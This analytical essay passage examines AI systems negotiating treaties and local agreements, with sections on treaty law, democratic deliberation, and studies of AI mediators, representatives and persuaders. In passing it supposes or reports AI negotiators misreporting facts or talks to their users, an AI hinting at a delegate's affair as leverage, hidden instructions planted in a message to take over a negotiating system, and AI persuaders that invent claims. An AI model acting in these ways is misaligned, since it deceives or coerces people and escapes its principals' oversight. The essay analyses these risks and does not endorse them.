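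Suppose instead that Norland's AI writes "we accept" without anyone's approval. Under Article 8, an act by a person without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and a program can hardly have more power than such a person. The International Law Commission mentions an American minister to Romania who signed two conventions without authority in 1908. He had obtained full powers for one by letting his government think he would sign a different treaty. In 1951, a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, apparently with authority only from Norway. Neither episode did lasting harm, because the treaties required ratification and the governments ratified them. A state can also confirm an unauthorised act by its conduct. If Norland demanded its August water under the text its AI had accepted, it could no longer easily disown that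 text.

Secret limits on a delegate's authority protect a state less well. Suppose Norland's cabinet authorised a delegate to sign for at most $40 million, and the delegate signed for $50 million because the AI wrongly reported that the price was within the limit. Under Article 47, Norland can't use the breach of this limit to invalidate its consent unless it told Ostria about the limit beforehand, which would have weakened its bargaining position. But if the treaty requires ratification, the government can still refuse to ratify it. Governments should therefore insist on ratification for any treaty that an AI has largely negotiated.

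### When an AI's false statement produces a treaty

Suppose Ostria's AI writes that the new dam will hold 80 million cubic metres according to a survey, when the survey's figure is 50 million. Norland agrees to pay $40 million, ratifies the treaty and then finds the survey.

Article 49 lets a state invoke fraud if another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct induced it to conclude the treaty. The International Law Commission meant fraudulent conduct to include "any false statements, misrepresentations or other deceitful proceedings" that produce consent a state would not otherwise have given. Ostria's ministry sent the message in Ostria's name, so Norland has a good argument that the conduct was Ostria's, but it would have more trouble showing that the conduct was fraudulent. The Commission distinguishes fraud from innocent misrepresentation, and Ostria will say the figure was an innocent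 misrepresentation if none of its officials knew it was false. The Commission had few precedents and left the exact scope of fraud to later practice.

Norland would do better to rely on error. Article 48 doesn't require anyone to have lied, and a mistake by one side is enough. The mistake must concern a fact that formed an essential basis of the state's consent, as the size of the dam probably did. Norland loses this argument if it contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have warned it. In a dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear, the International Court of Justice also ruled out errors that a state could have avoided. The Commission dropped those words because the rule would then rarely have applied, so Norland's failure to ask for the survey might not defeat its claim. A note from its own AI that the figure looked too high could defeat it, because the note might count as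 a warning.

Fraud is the more valuable claim if Norland can prove it. Norland could then cancel the whole treaty or, if the affected clauses are separable, only those clauses. It could also ask Ostria to restore the earlier position, but Ostria could not ask the same of Norland. Either claim would be slow. Norland must notify Ostria and normally wait at least three months. If Ostria objects and a year passes without a solution, Norland can start conciliation, but the conciliators can't impose a result. If Norland carries on with the treaty after learning the truth, it may lose the right to make either claim.

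The rules on corruption and coercion assume a human representative. Article 50 covers a representative corrupted by another negotiating state. An AI can't take a bribe, but Ostria could pay the supplier of Norland's AI negotiator to weaken it. The supplier would be hard to describe as Norland's representative, so fraud may again be the better argument. Fraud may also be the better argument if Ostria hides instructions in a message to take control of Norland's system, which looks like a "deceitful proceeding". If a mining company paid the supplier without Ostria's knowledge, the treaty would probably stand. In the International Law Commission's debates, a speaker objected that a broader rule could deprive an innocent state of its treaty because of a private company's actions.

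Under Article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if it was obtained by personally threatening the state's representative. The International Law Commission counts a threat to ruin the representative's career by exposing a private indiscretion. An AI that found evidence of a delegate's affair and hinted at it could therefore invalidate the consent it was trying to obtain. Subtler manipulation, such as reminding a nervous official of an old mistake, would probably break none of these rules.

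### Bargaining abroad and at home

Even an honest and properly signed treaty fails if the legislature rejects it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes national leaders as negotiating at two tables, one with their foreign counterparts and the other with parties, ministries and interest groups at home. A country's "win-set" is all the agreements that would win domestic approval, and two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Approval can also be informal, since trade unions can defeat an agreement by refusing to cooperate with it.

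Suppose Norland's parliament has 100 seats, and each of three groups votes for a treaty only if its own voters gain. The table shows the gains from two packages, in millions of dollars.

| | Towns (40 seats) | Farmers (35 seats) | Fishing ports (25 seats) | Total gain | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 100 | −15 | −5 | 80 | 40 |
| Package B | 35 | 20 | −5 | 50 | 75 |

If the mandate is to get the most for Norland, the AI chooses package A. Parliament rejects it by 60 votes to 40, and Norland gets nothing. The AI would have chosen package B if it had multiplied each package's gain by its chance of approval. Package A has a 10 per cent chance and package B a 90 per cent chance, so their expected gains are $8 million and $45 million.

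But Norland's government could do better than package B. If it moved $20 million of the towns' gain to the farmers, package A would leave the towns with $80 million and the farmers with $5 million, and would pass with 75 votes. An AI negotiating with Ostria can't offer this transfer, because only Norland's government can tax the towns. The AI can only report that the better treaty depends on a domestic agreement.

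Foreign pressure can also help one side of a domestic argument. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1 per cent of national income, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices, and Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth. According to Putnam, a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the demand to win. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press them harder on oil. An AI with the official American position as its mandate would have resisted that pressure.

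Strict written mandates make dishonest requests harder to hide, as the die-roll experiments suggest, but Putnam warns that binding instructions can exclude agreements that both countries would have ratified. A government could reasonably set strict limits on what its AI may claim while giving it more freedom to explore possible agreements.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose parliament approves the river treaty, which requires Ostria to release an average of 10 cubic metres a second over August. In the first dry year, Ostria meets that average by releasing 40 for just under eight days and nothing for the rest of the month, and Millford's wells fail. Norland's AI had given up a daily minimum in return for a lower payment, and nobody in the ministry had noticed.

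The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in 2004. People usually blame a machine's operator only if the operator could control the machine and predict what it would do. Matthias argued that nobody can predict a learning machine's behaviour well enough to meet this condition, which leaves a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm the machine causes.

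One reply is that the officials who deploy such a system remain responsible. Norland's officials didn't choose the monthly average, but they did choose to let an unpredictable system bargain over a town's water, and they could have asked an engineer to read the draft. Thomas Hobbes held a similar view of human representatives. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) quotes his rule that a representative who makes a covenant with someone's authority binds that person as if that person had made it. The reply is convincing for known kinds of failure, such as AI negotiators misreporting talks to their users, which experiments have already shown. It is less convincing if the ministry tested its system carefully and a fault then appeared that nobody had seen before.

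Officials could also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a high-ranking person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. If Norland's foreign minister signed such a statement for its negotiating system, Millford would know whom to hold responsible, and she would have a reason to test the system. But she may well leave office before the first dry August. Agreeing to take the blame also wouldn't give her the knowledge she would need to deserve it.

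Others doubt that the gap is new. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. A treaty that forty officials drafted over six years already has this problem. Using an AI in their place could make it worse, because a parliamentary committee can question officials about what they knew. But an AI can also leave a complete log, which people rarely do, and that could make responsibility easier to trace.

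The gap seems hardest to close when no single negotiation caused the harm. Baronchelli reports an experiment in which LLM agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed one on its own. If the systems of fifty foreign ministries came in the same way to treat a monthly average as the normal way to write a water clause, no minister would have chosen that norm. *Large Language Models and International Law* raises the related worry that widespread use of LLMs could change what people take the law to be, and that states might try to plant their views in the training data.

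### Whether human sign-off closes the gap

Requiring an official to approve the final text settles the legal question of who consented, but it closes the responsibility gap only if the official understands the text and could refuse to approve it.

Ministers already sign long treaties without knowing how their staff settled every annex. But a minister can question her staff, who risk their careers if they mislead her. An AI can answer questions too, but its account may be wrong, as Pan and colleagues found. Officials may also trust it too easily, as users of the AI advisor in the chip-trading game seemed to.

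An official doesn't always need to know how the terms were negotiated. She can judge a payment of $40 million from the text and the budget. But she can't tell from the text that the AI gave up the daily minimum, or that a false statement persuaded Ostria to accept another clause. For that, she would need a record of the main alternatives and what each would have required in return, and a source for every factual claim her side made.

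Somebody must then check that record. Suppose the AI made 200 factual claims and ten were false. An official who checks 20 at random will miss all ten about a third of the time, and one who checks 50 will miss them all about one time in twenty. Such checks take a few days, so a minister who receives the text the night before a summit can't do them. Her signature would give legal consent, but it would be a poor basis for blaming her personally for the monthly average. It would be better to blame whoever arranged for her to sign without time to check.

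### Political accountability

In international law, Norland itself is responsible for the treaty. Under the United Nations convention, it must perform the treaty in good faith and generally can't use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so. Delegating to an AI doesn't change any of this. But a state's legal responsibility may not affect the minister, so citizens also rely on political accountability: she must give reasons, face voters and sometimes resign.

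Resignation is the form of political accountability least affected by delegating negotiation to an AI, because it doesn't require personal fault. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although an official inquiry later cleared the government of blame for Argentina's decision to invade. A minister could similarly resign over an AI's mistake.

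Voters can also still hold a minister to account at elections, but they need to know which choices she made. In 1978, according to Putnam, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended in public to resist a policy that he privately favoured. Software would let a minister hide her own choices in a similar way. She could claim that the analysis had found no better deal, and few voters could check.

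Giving reasons is the most vulnerable part. If the minister had made the trade herself, she could say that Ostria wanted another $15 million for a daily minimum and that she had expected the wells to cope. Voters might think her judgement poor, but they could argue with it. If the AI made the trade and nobody noticed, she can defend the clause afterwards but can't give her reason for choosing it, because she didn't choose it. Parliament could fairly decide whether to ratify the treaty on its quality alone, but it would not learn which other treaties were possible.

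### Agreements between parties

Putnam's two-level negotiators include the leaders of coalition parties, who bargain with another party and then have to persuade their own members. Germany's Social Democrats, for example, have put coalition agreements to a membership vote. Courts generally don't enforce these agreements, and the Vienna Convention's rules on authority, error and fraud don't apply to them. A party that feels cheated can block its partner's bills, leave the government or complain to voters.

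Governments can keep promises that no one can enforce. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the Bonn deal more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices, and nothing in the deal would have protected them if he had not. Putnam attributes Carter's keeping his promise to the serious political and diplomatic consequences of breaking it. He adds that the negotiators seemed to assume that each leader would keep a promise that was clear and within his power.

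A promise that an AI negotiated is weaker on this account. The leader can say that the software wrote it and she never meant it, so breaking it is less shameful. The promise may also be less clear. Coalition agreements contain phrases such as "a fair reform of pensions", and the people who negotiated them remember roughly what they had in mind. If two AI systems settled the words, neither leader has that memory, and the log would show only what the systems wrote, not what the leaders understood. Party leaders should therefore settle the main promises in person, even if they use AI to calculate what each would cost.

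### What a government could hand over

The case for delegation is strongest where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. If the river treaty covers six issues with five options each, there are 15,625 possible packages. Software could score them all using the cabinet's priorities and estimates of what Ostria and each group in parliament would accept, then show the minister the ten most promising. It might find a combination, like the one at Bonn, that no ministry would have proposed alone. The minister would still choose and could explain the choice. The cabinet has to set the priorities because they are political judgements. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center are working on AI tools for diplomatic negotiation and guidelines for their use, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*.

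Software could also help draft technical annexes by proposing measuring stations, converting units and comparing translations. States can correct mistakes in wording without affecting the treaty's validity, but a technical detail can decide who bears a loss, as the monthly average did. Almost all the cases of error that the International Law Commission found were geographical, and most involved maps. Norland's mandate for the annex should therefore state the result the details must preserve, such as at least 6 cubic metres a second every day. An engineer could then test the draft against the records of a dry year before anyone approves it.

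Governments might also let software carry out some of the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses agents that follow a treaty's text and how far states would be responsible for what those agents do. Norland and Ostria could let a program control the flow through the sluices within the treaty's range, say 6 to 14 cubic metres a second. The program would need permission from an official from each country to go outside that range.

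## What delegated negotiation does to human deliberation

People have to decide what they want before Norland's cabinet or Millford's council can write a mandate. Bargaining theory, including Nash's formula, takes their preferences as given, but deliberation may change them.

Suppose Millford values control of the August releases at $300,000, entirely because of its cannery, and control of the winter level at $100,000. At a public meeting, a foreman says the cannery could move its main run to June for $40,000. Control of the August releases is now worth at most $40,000 to the town, less than control of the winter level. Then a family from Eastbrook describes the flood two winters ago, and some residents decide that they don't want to profit from a level that puts those houses at risk. The meeting has corrected a factual assumption and changed what some residents care about. An AI negotiator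 with the original mandate would have fought for and won control of the August releases, which the town hardly needed.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction between strategic and communicative action in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In strategic action, a speaker tries to get a result out of other people by whatever works, including offers, threats and silence. In communicative action, speakers try to reach an understanding by making claims that the others can challenge, and an agreement counts only if it rests on reasons that everyone accepts. A speaker can tell the truth and still act strategically, as Millford's mayor would if she made a truthful threat to buy from the upstream farms. She would act communicatively if she explained why the town needs the water and was prepared to drop the demand if Eastbrook's clerk had a better argument.

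An AI negotiator with a fixed mandate can't drop the demand, however good the clerk's argument is. At best, it can report the argument to the council.

A common reply is that real politics always mixes arguing and bargaining. Habermas himself accepted that some conflicts of interest can be settled only by compromise, provided the bargaining rules are fair. The political theorist Jon Elster found both in the constitutional assemblies in Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789. He also noticed that people speaking in public have to present their private interests as the common good, and sometimes moderate their demands to keep this believable.

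In politics, people argue and bargain in the same conversation. This doesn't make delegation safer, because a town that hands its bargaining to AI agents also hands over much of its arguing.

How much this matters depends on the role the AI plays:

- A mediator helps people find a position they can share. The main danger is that it smooths over real disagreement.
- A representative speaks for someone who is absent, and may get that person wrong.
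- A persuader tries to change people's minds, and may do so with bad reasons.

### A mediator between people

The best evidence on AI mediators comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system at Google DeepMind that they named the Habermas Machine. It works in small groups, usually of five people, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

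1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best drafts. It prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. People rank these drafts and privately criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements, and they vote again.

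A round takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to each other.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the experiment can't show how the system compares with an experienced mediator.

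Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five can move the score by 40, so the rise equals about one person changing sides in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

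Participants' own reports suggest that the system often expressed their existing views better than they had. They said their view had moved towards the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the group's final statement over their own original opinion as the better expression of their current view.

Tessler and colleagues had 75 more groups read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator, to check whether this would have the same effect. Division did not fall. They call this unmediated exchange, but participants could not answer each other or ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the Habermas Machine works better than a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

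There is fairly reassuring evidence that a system seeking broad approval need not ignore minorities. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the critiques. People still moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group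 that starts out misinformed can agree on something false.

Critics object more to the aim than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This answers part of the objection, since a statement that records a disagreement about price is useful. But the system selects drafts by predicted approval, so it may choose a vague statement over a clear account of a conflict.

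*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. A later essay from members of the DeepMind team, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, concedes that people who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, but adds that private contributions may be franker because nobody is trying to please the others. No independent team appears to have replicated the main experiments. The essay cites a study of a different kind of AI moderator, on a Stanford platform, in which participants rated the discussions as highly as human-moderated ones.

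The same essay speculates that several governments could use such a mediator to negotiate the text of an agreement. This would be a much harder test. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith, and nobody in their experiments gained anything by pretending. If Millford and Eastbrook knew that critiques from the minority pull the text toward its position, each would have a reason to exaggerate its complaints. The mediator might help them agree that both towns need a reliable supply and protection from floods, but they would still have to bargain over the $200,000.

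### A representative for someone who is absent

A mediator still needs people to read, write and come back. An AI representative would save them that time by taking part in their place.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the critique that a particular person would have written, given that person's opinion and the group's draft statement. They used Habermas Machine data from 1,662 discussions by 2,290 people. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant had worried that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model's critique for that participant only expressed agreement with the draft. The larger model's critique also expressed agreement, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people leave.

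Jarrett and colleagues don't require a representative to use the same words as the person. They judge it by the outcome:

loss from using a representative = person's expected benefit when taking part − person's expected benefit when represented

A Millford farmer might rate the final statement 5.8 out of 7 if she took part and 5.7 if a model took her place. That is a loss of only 0.1, even if the model put her case quite differently. By this measure, the final statements lost little or none of their estimated value when trained models replaced one member of a group or all of them. Untrained models did significantly worse.

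The estimates came from another model, and no participant judged whether the representative had spoken for them. The test with one replacement was also easy to pass because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, which limited the damage a poor representative could do. People still wrote the opinions themselves. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations that help design better procedures, and say they do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

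Others have tried to predict citizens' choices directly. In "augmented democracy", software agents would extend people's participation by estimating their views on many more issues than they have time to consider. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs of policy proposals. It fine-tuned six LLMs on some of these choices and had them predict others. According to the 2026 version of the study, the models beat a rule that assumes people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their own side of politics. That standard is low, because the rule uses only one fact about each person. A system can beat a low standard and still often be wrong, like the agents in Project Swap, which agreed with their users about books 61 per cent of the time.

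The Brazilian study also found that adding the models' predictions to a random sample gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted than the sample alone. Predictions can be useful for a population even when they are often wrong about individuals. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents support a water deal and software predicts each resident's view correctly 75 per cent of the time. It will correctly identify 450 supporters and mistake 100 opponents for supporters, so it will still find a majority of 550 in favour, even though it misrepresents 250 people.

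The errors may be more common for some groups than for others. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, review studies that used LLMs in place of survey respondents. The models' answers tended to cluster around the middle and understate how much real people differ. One study compared 39 models with a large American survey and found that, depending on the model, accuracy was significantly lower for certain racial and income groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that models may misjudge people who struggle to express their views or who don't write standard English. If the software were right about 90 per cent of cannery managers and 60 per cent of seasonal workers, its total could favour the managers without anyone intending it.

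*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives deliberate with each other. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes about them, and then joins discussions when the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose its own. Users can correct anything the agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

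By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores meaning greater similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes about their users scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

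This suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing some of what users thought. The evidence is limited because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit for an interview may hold more distinctive views. Similar opinions may also be accurate. A better test would have users write their own opinions before seeing what their agents had written.

Agreement on Habermolt can also fail to reflect the views of the people it is meant to represent. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent reviews it. A statement can therefore win partly on rankings from people who have never seen it and whose agents haven't considered it.

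Better prediction would not remove the most basic objection, that a prediction is neither consent nor participation. If software predicts with 99 per cent confidence that a farmer would accept the reservoir deal, she still hasn't accepted it, and she can refuse for a reason nobody foresaw. A council's mandate differs from a prediction because the council decided to give it.

Elected politicians also make decisions their voters never approved, but voters chose those politicians and can question and remove them. Someone whose vote is only predicted has taken no part in the decision and learned nothing from it. At the meeting, the farmer might also have changed her mind or her neighbours' minds. A model could try to predict that too, but her own views and knowledge would stay the same.

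### A persuader with a side to argue

Deliberation is supposed to change minds through good reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI changes minds, regardless of whether its reasons are good. In three of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

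The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further the AI moved it.

| Human persuader | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
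| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Conditions favoured a strong performance by the debaters, who included four world champions. They helped to choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

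In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work that likewise found factual detail more important than tailoring messages to the listener, although one study found that tailoring helped a lot.

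More facts may improve public debate if they are true. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost completely unable to tell when the AI was making things up. In Habermas's terms, the AI was acting strategically even when everything it wrote was correct, because the researchers had assigned it a position that no reply could have led it to abandon.

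The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

A temporary effect may be enough for a negotiator. If Millford's system changes the clerk's opinion on Thursday and she signs on Friday, the contract will still bind Eastbrook after she changes her mind back. A waiting period before signature would help only if it were long enough for the effect to fade, and these experiments don't show how much of it remains after a week.

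Officials may be harder to persuade than paid volunteers with nothing at stake, because they have instructions, colleagues and a reason to distrust the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test negotiators or politicians, and say that such people might also be better persuaders. Knowing more about the issue gave only limited protection, since the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Telling officials that they are dealing with an AI may not protect them much either, because earlier research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

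The experiment with the slower AI suggests a more practical defence. Eastbrook could insist on short messages, a minimum time between them and a source for each factual claim. These rules would give the clerk time to check what she reads, though the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

Citizens are more exposed because a government could use the same model to negotiate a treaty and then to persuade voters to support it, in millions of private conversations that its opponents never see. Ratification protects the public less if the model that negotiated the treaty also shaped public opinion about it.

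An AI negotiator could also change what the people it represents want. Stocker and Lehr argue that people and the agents they rely on influence each other, so that an agent gradually shapes its user's goals, though they don't measure this effect. If they are right, a council that drafts its mandate with its AI negotiator's help may be telling the negotiator to pursue goals that the negotiator suggested.

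### What people might lose

Negotiating in person gives people practice in compromise. A councillor who has to give up the August releases learns which concessions her voters will forgive and how to defend them. Councillors would plausibly lose this skill if software negotiated for them for ten years, but nobody appears to have followed a public body long enough to find out.

Negotiators also get to know their opponents. After four days of talks, Millford's mayor would know that the clerk dreads another flood, and this could help them in a later crisis. The available evidence is mixed. People who used the Habermas Machine often reported learning about other viewpoints, though they had never spoken to each other. But Hoshino and colleagues describe an experiment in which 3,552 people played simple economic games, and those who knew they faced an LLM were less trusting, fair and cooperative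 than those who faced a person. If the clerk treats Millford's software the same way, the towns' relationship could suffer even when the software behaves well.

People may accept a decision they dislike because they had a say in it. In surveys after the Habermas Machine sessions, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and almost none felt pressure to adopt a view. But everyone surveyed had agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI. Neither result shows whether residents would accept a water deal that software had negotiated for them. Even if they did, that would not prove the deal was legitimate, because people can be content with a process that gave them no real say.

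The last fear is that people will no longer state their reasons in public. Elster's speakers moderated their demands because they had an audience. Two AI systems that exchange private messages have none, and the moral distance of delegating could weaken restraint further. No experiment has tested this argument by comparing the demands principals make when their AI's messages will be public with those they make when the messages will stay secret. The same concern applies to human diplomats, who do much of their work in private.

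### What people might gain

Public deliberation among people has serious faults of its own, including slowness. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how the United States took 20 years to rewrite its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and experts argued over how to weigh waiting time, urgency and life expectancy, and both doctors and patient groups praised the result.

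The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including many people, treating them equally and having them think carefully. An election includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but requires little thought. A citizens' assembly encourages careful thought among equals but includes very few people.

AI might ease this conflict by reaching more people. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, and the United Nations used Remesh to gather the views of thousands of Libyans. But collecting many opinions is easier than getting many people to deliberate. Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine only with small groups, though they expect it to work for hundreds of people because newer models can read a thousand opinions at once.

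Patience is another likely benefit. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI doesn't tire and can keep talking for as long as the other person wants. Millford's council could use one to explain the reservoir deal to every resident and record their objections, which no official has time to do. But the paper lists this stamina as a reason AI could become more persuasive than people, so the benefit to residents depends on whether the system's task is to listen to them or to win them over.

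The most attractive promise of AI representatives is that they could give a voice to people who lack time. A seasonal worker with two jobs can't attend three evening meetings about the reservoir, while the cannery can send a lawyer to each. A ten-minute interview with an AI representative might be her only chance to take part. But no study has shown that such systems increase the influence of people like her, and some of those who most need a representative may belong to the groups that LLMs predict worst. Millford could cheaply test the software's accuracy by interviewing a few dozen residents who never come to meetings, having the software write their opinions on the deal, and paying them to mark its mistakes.
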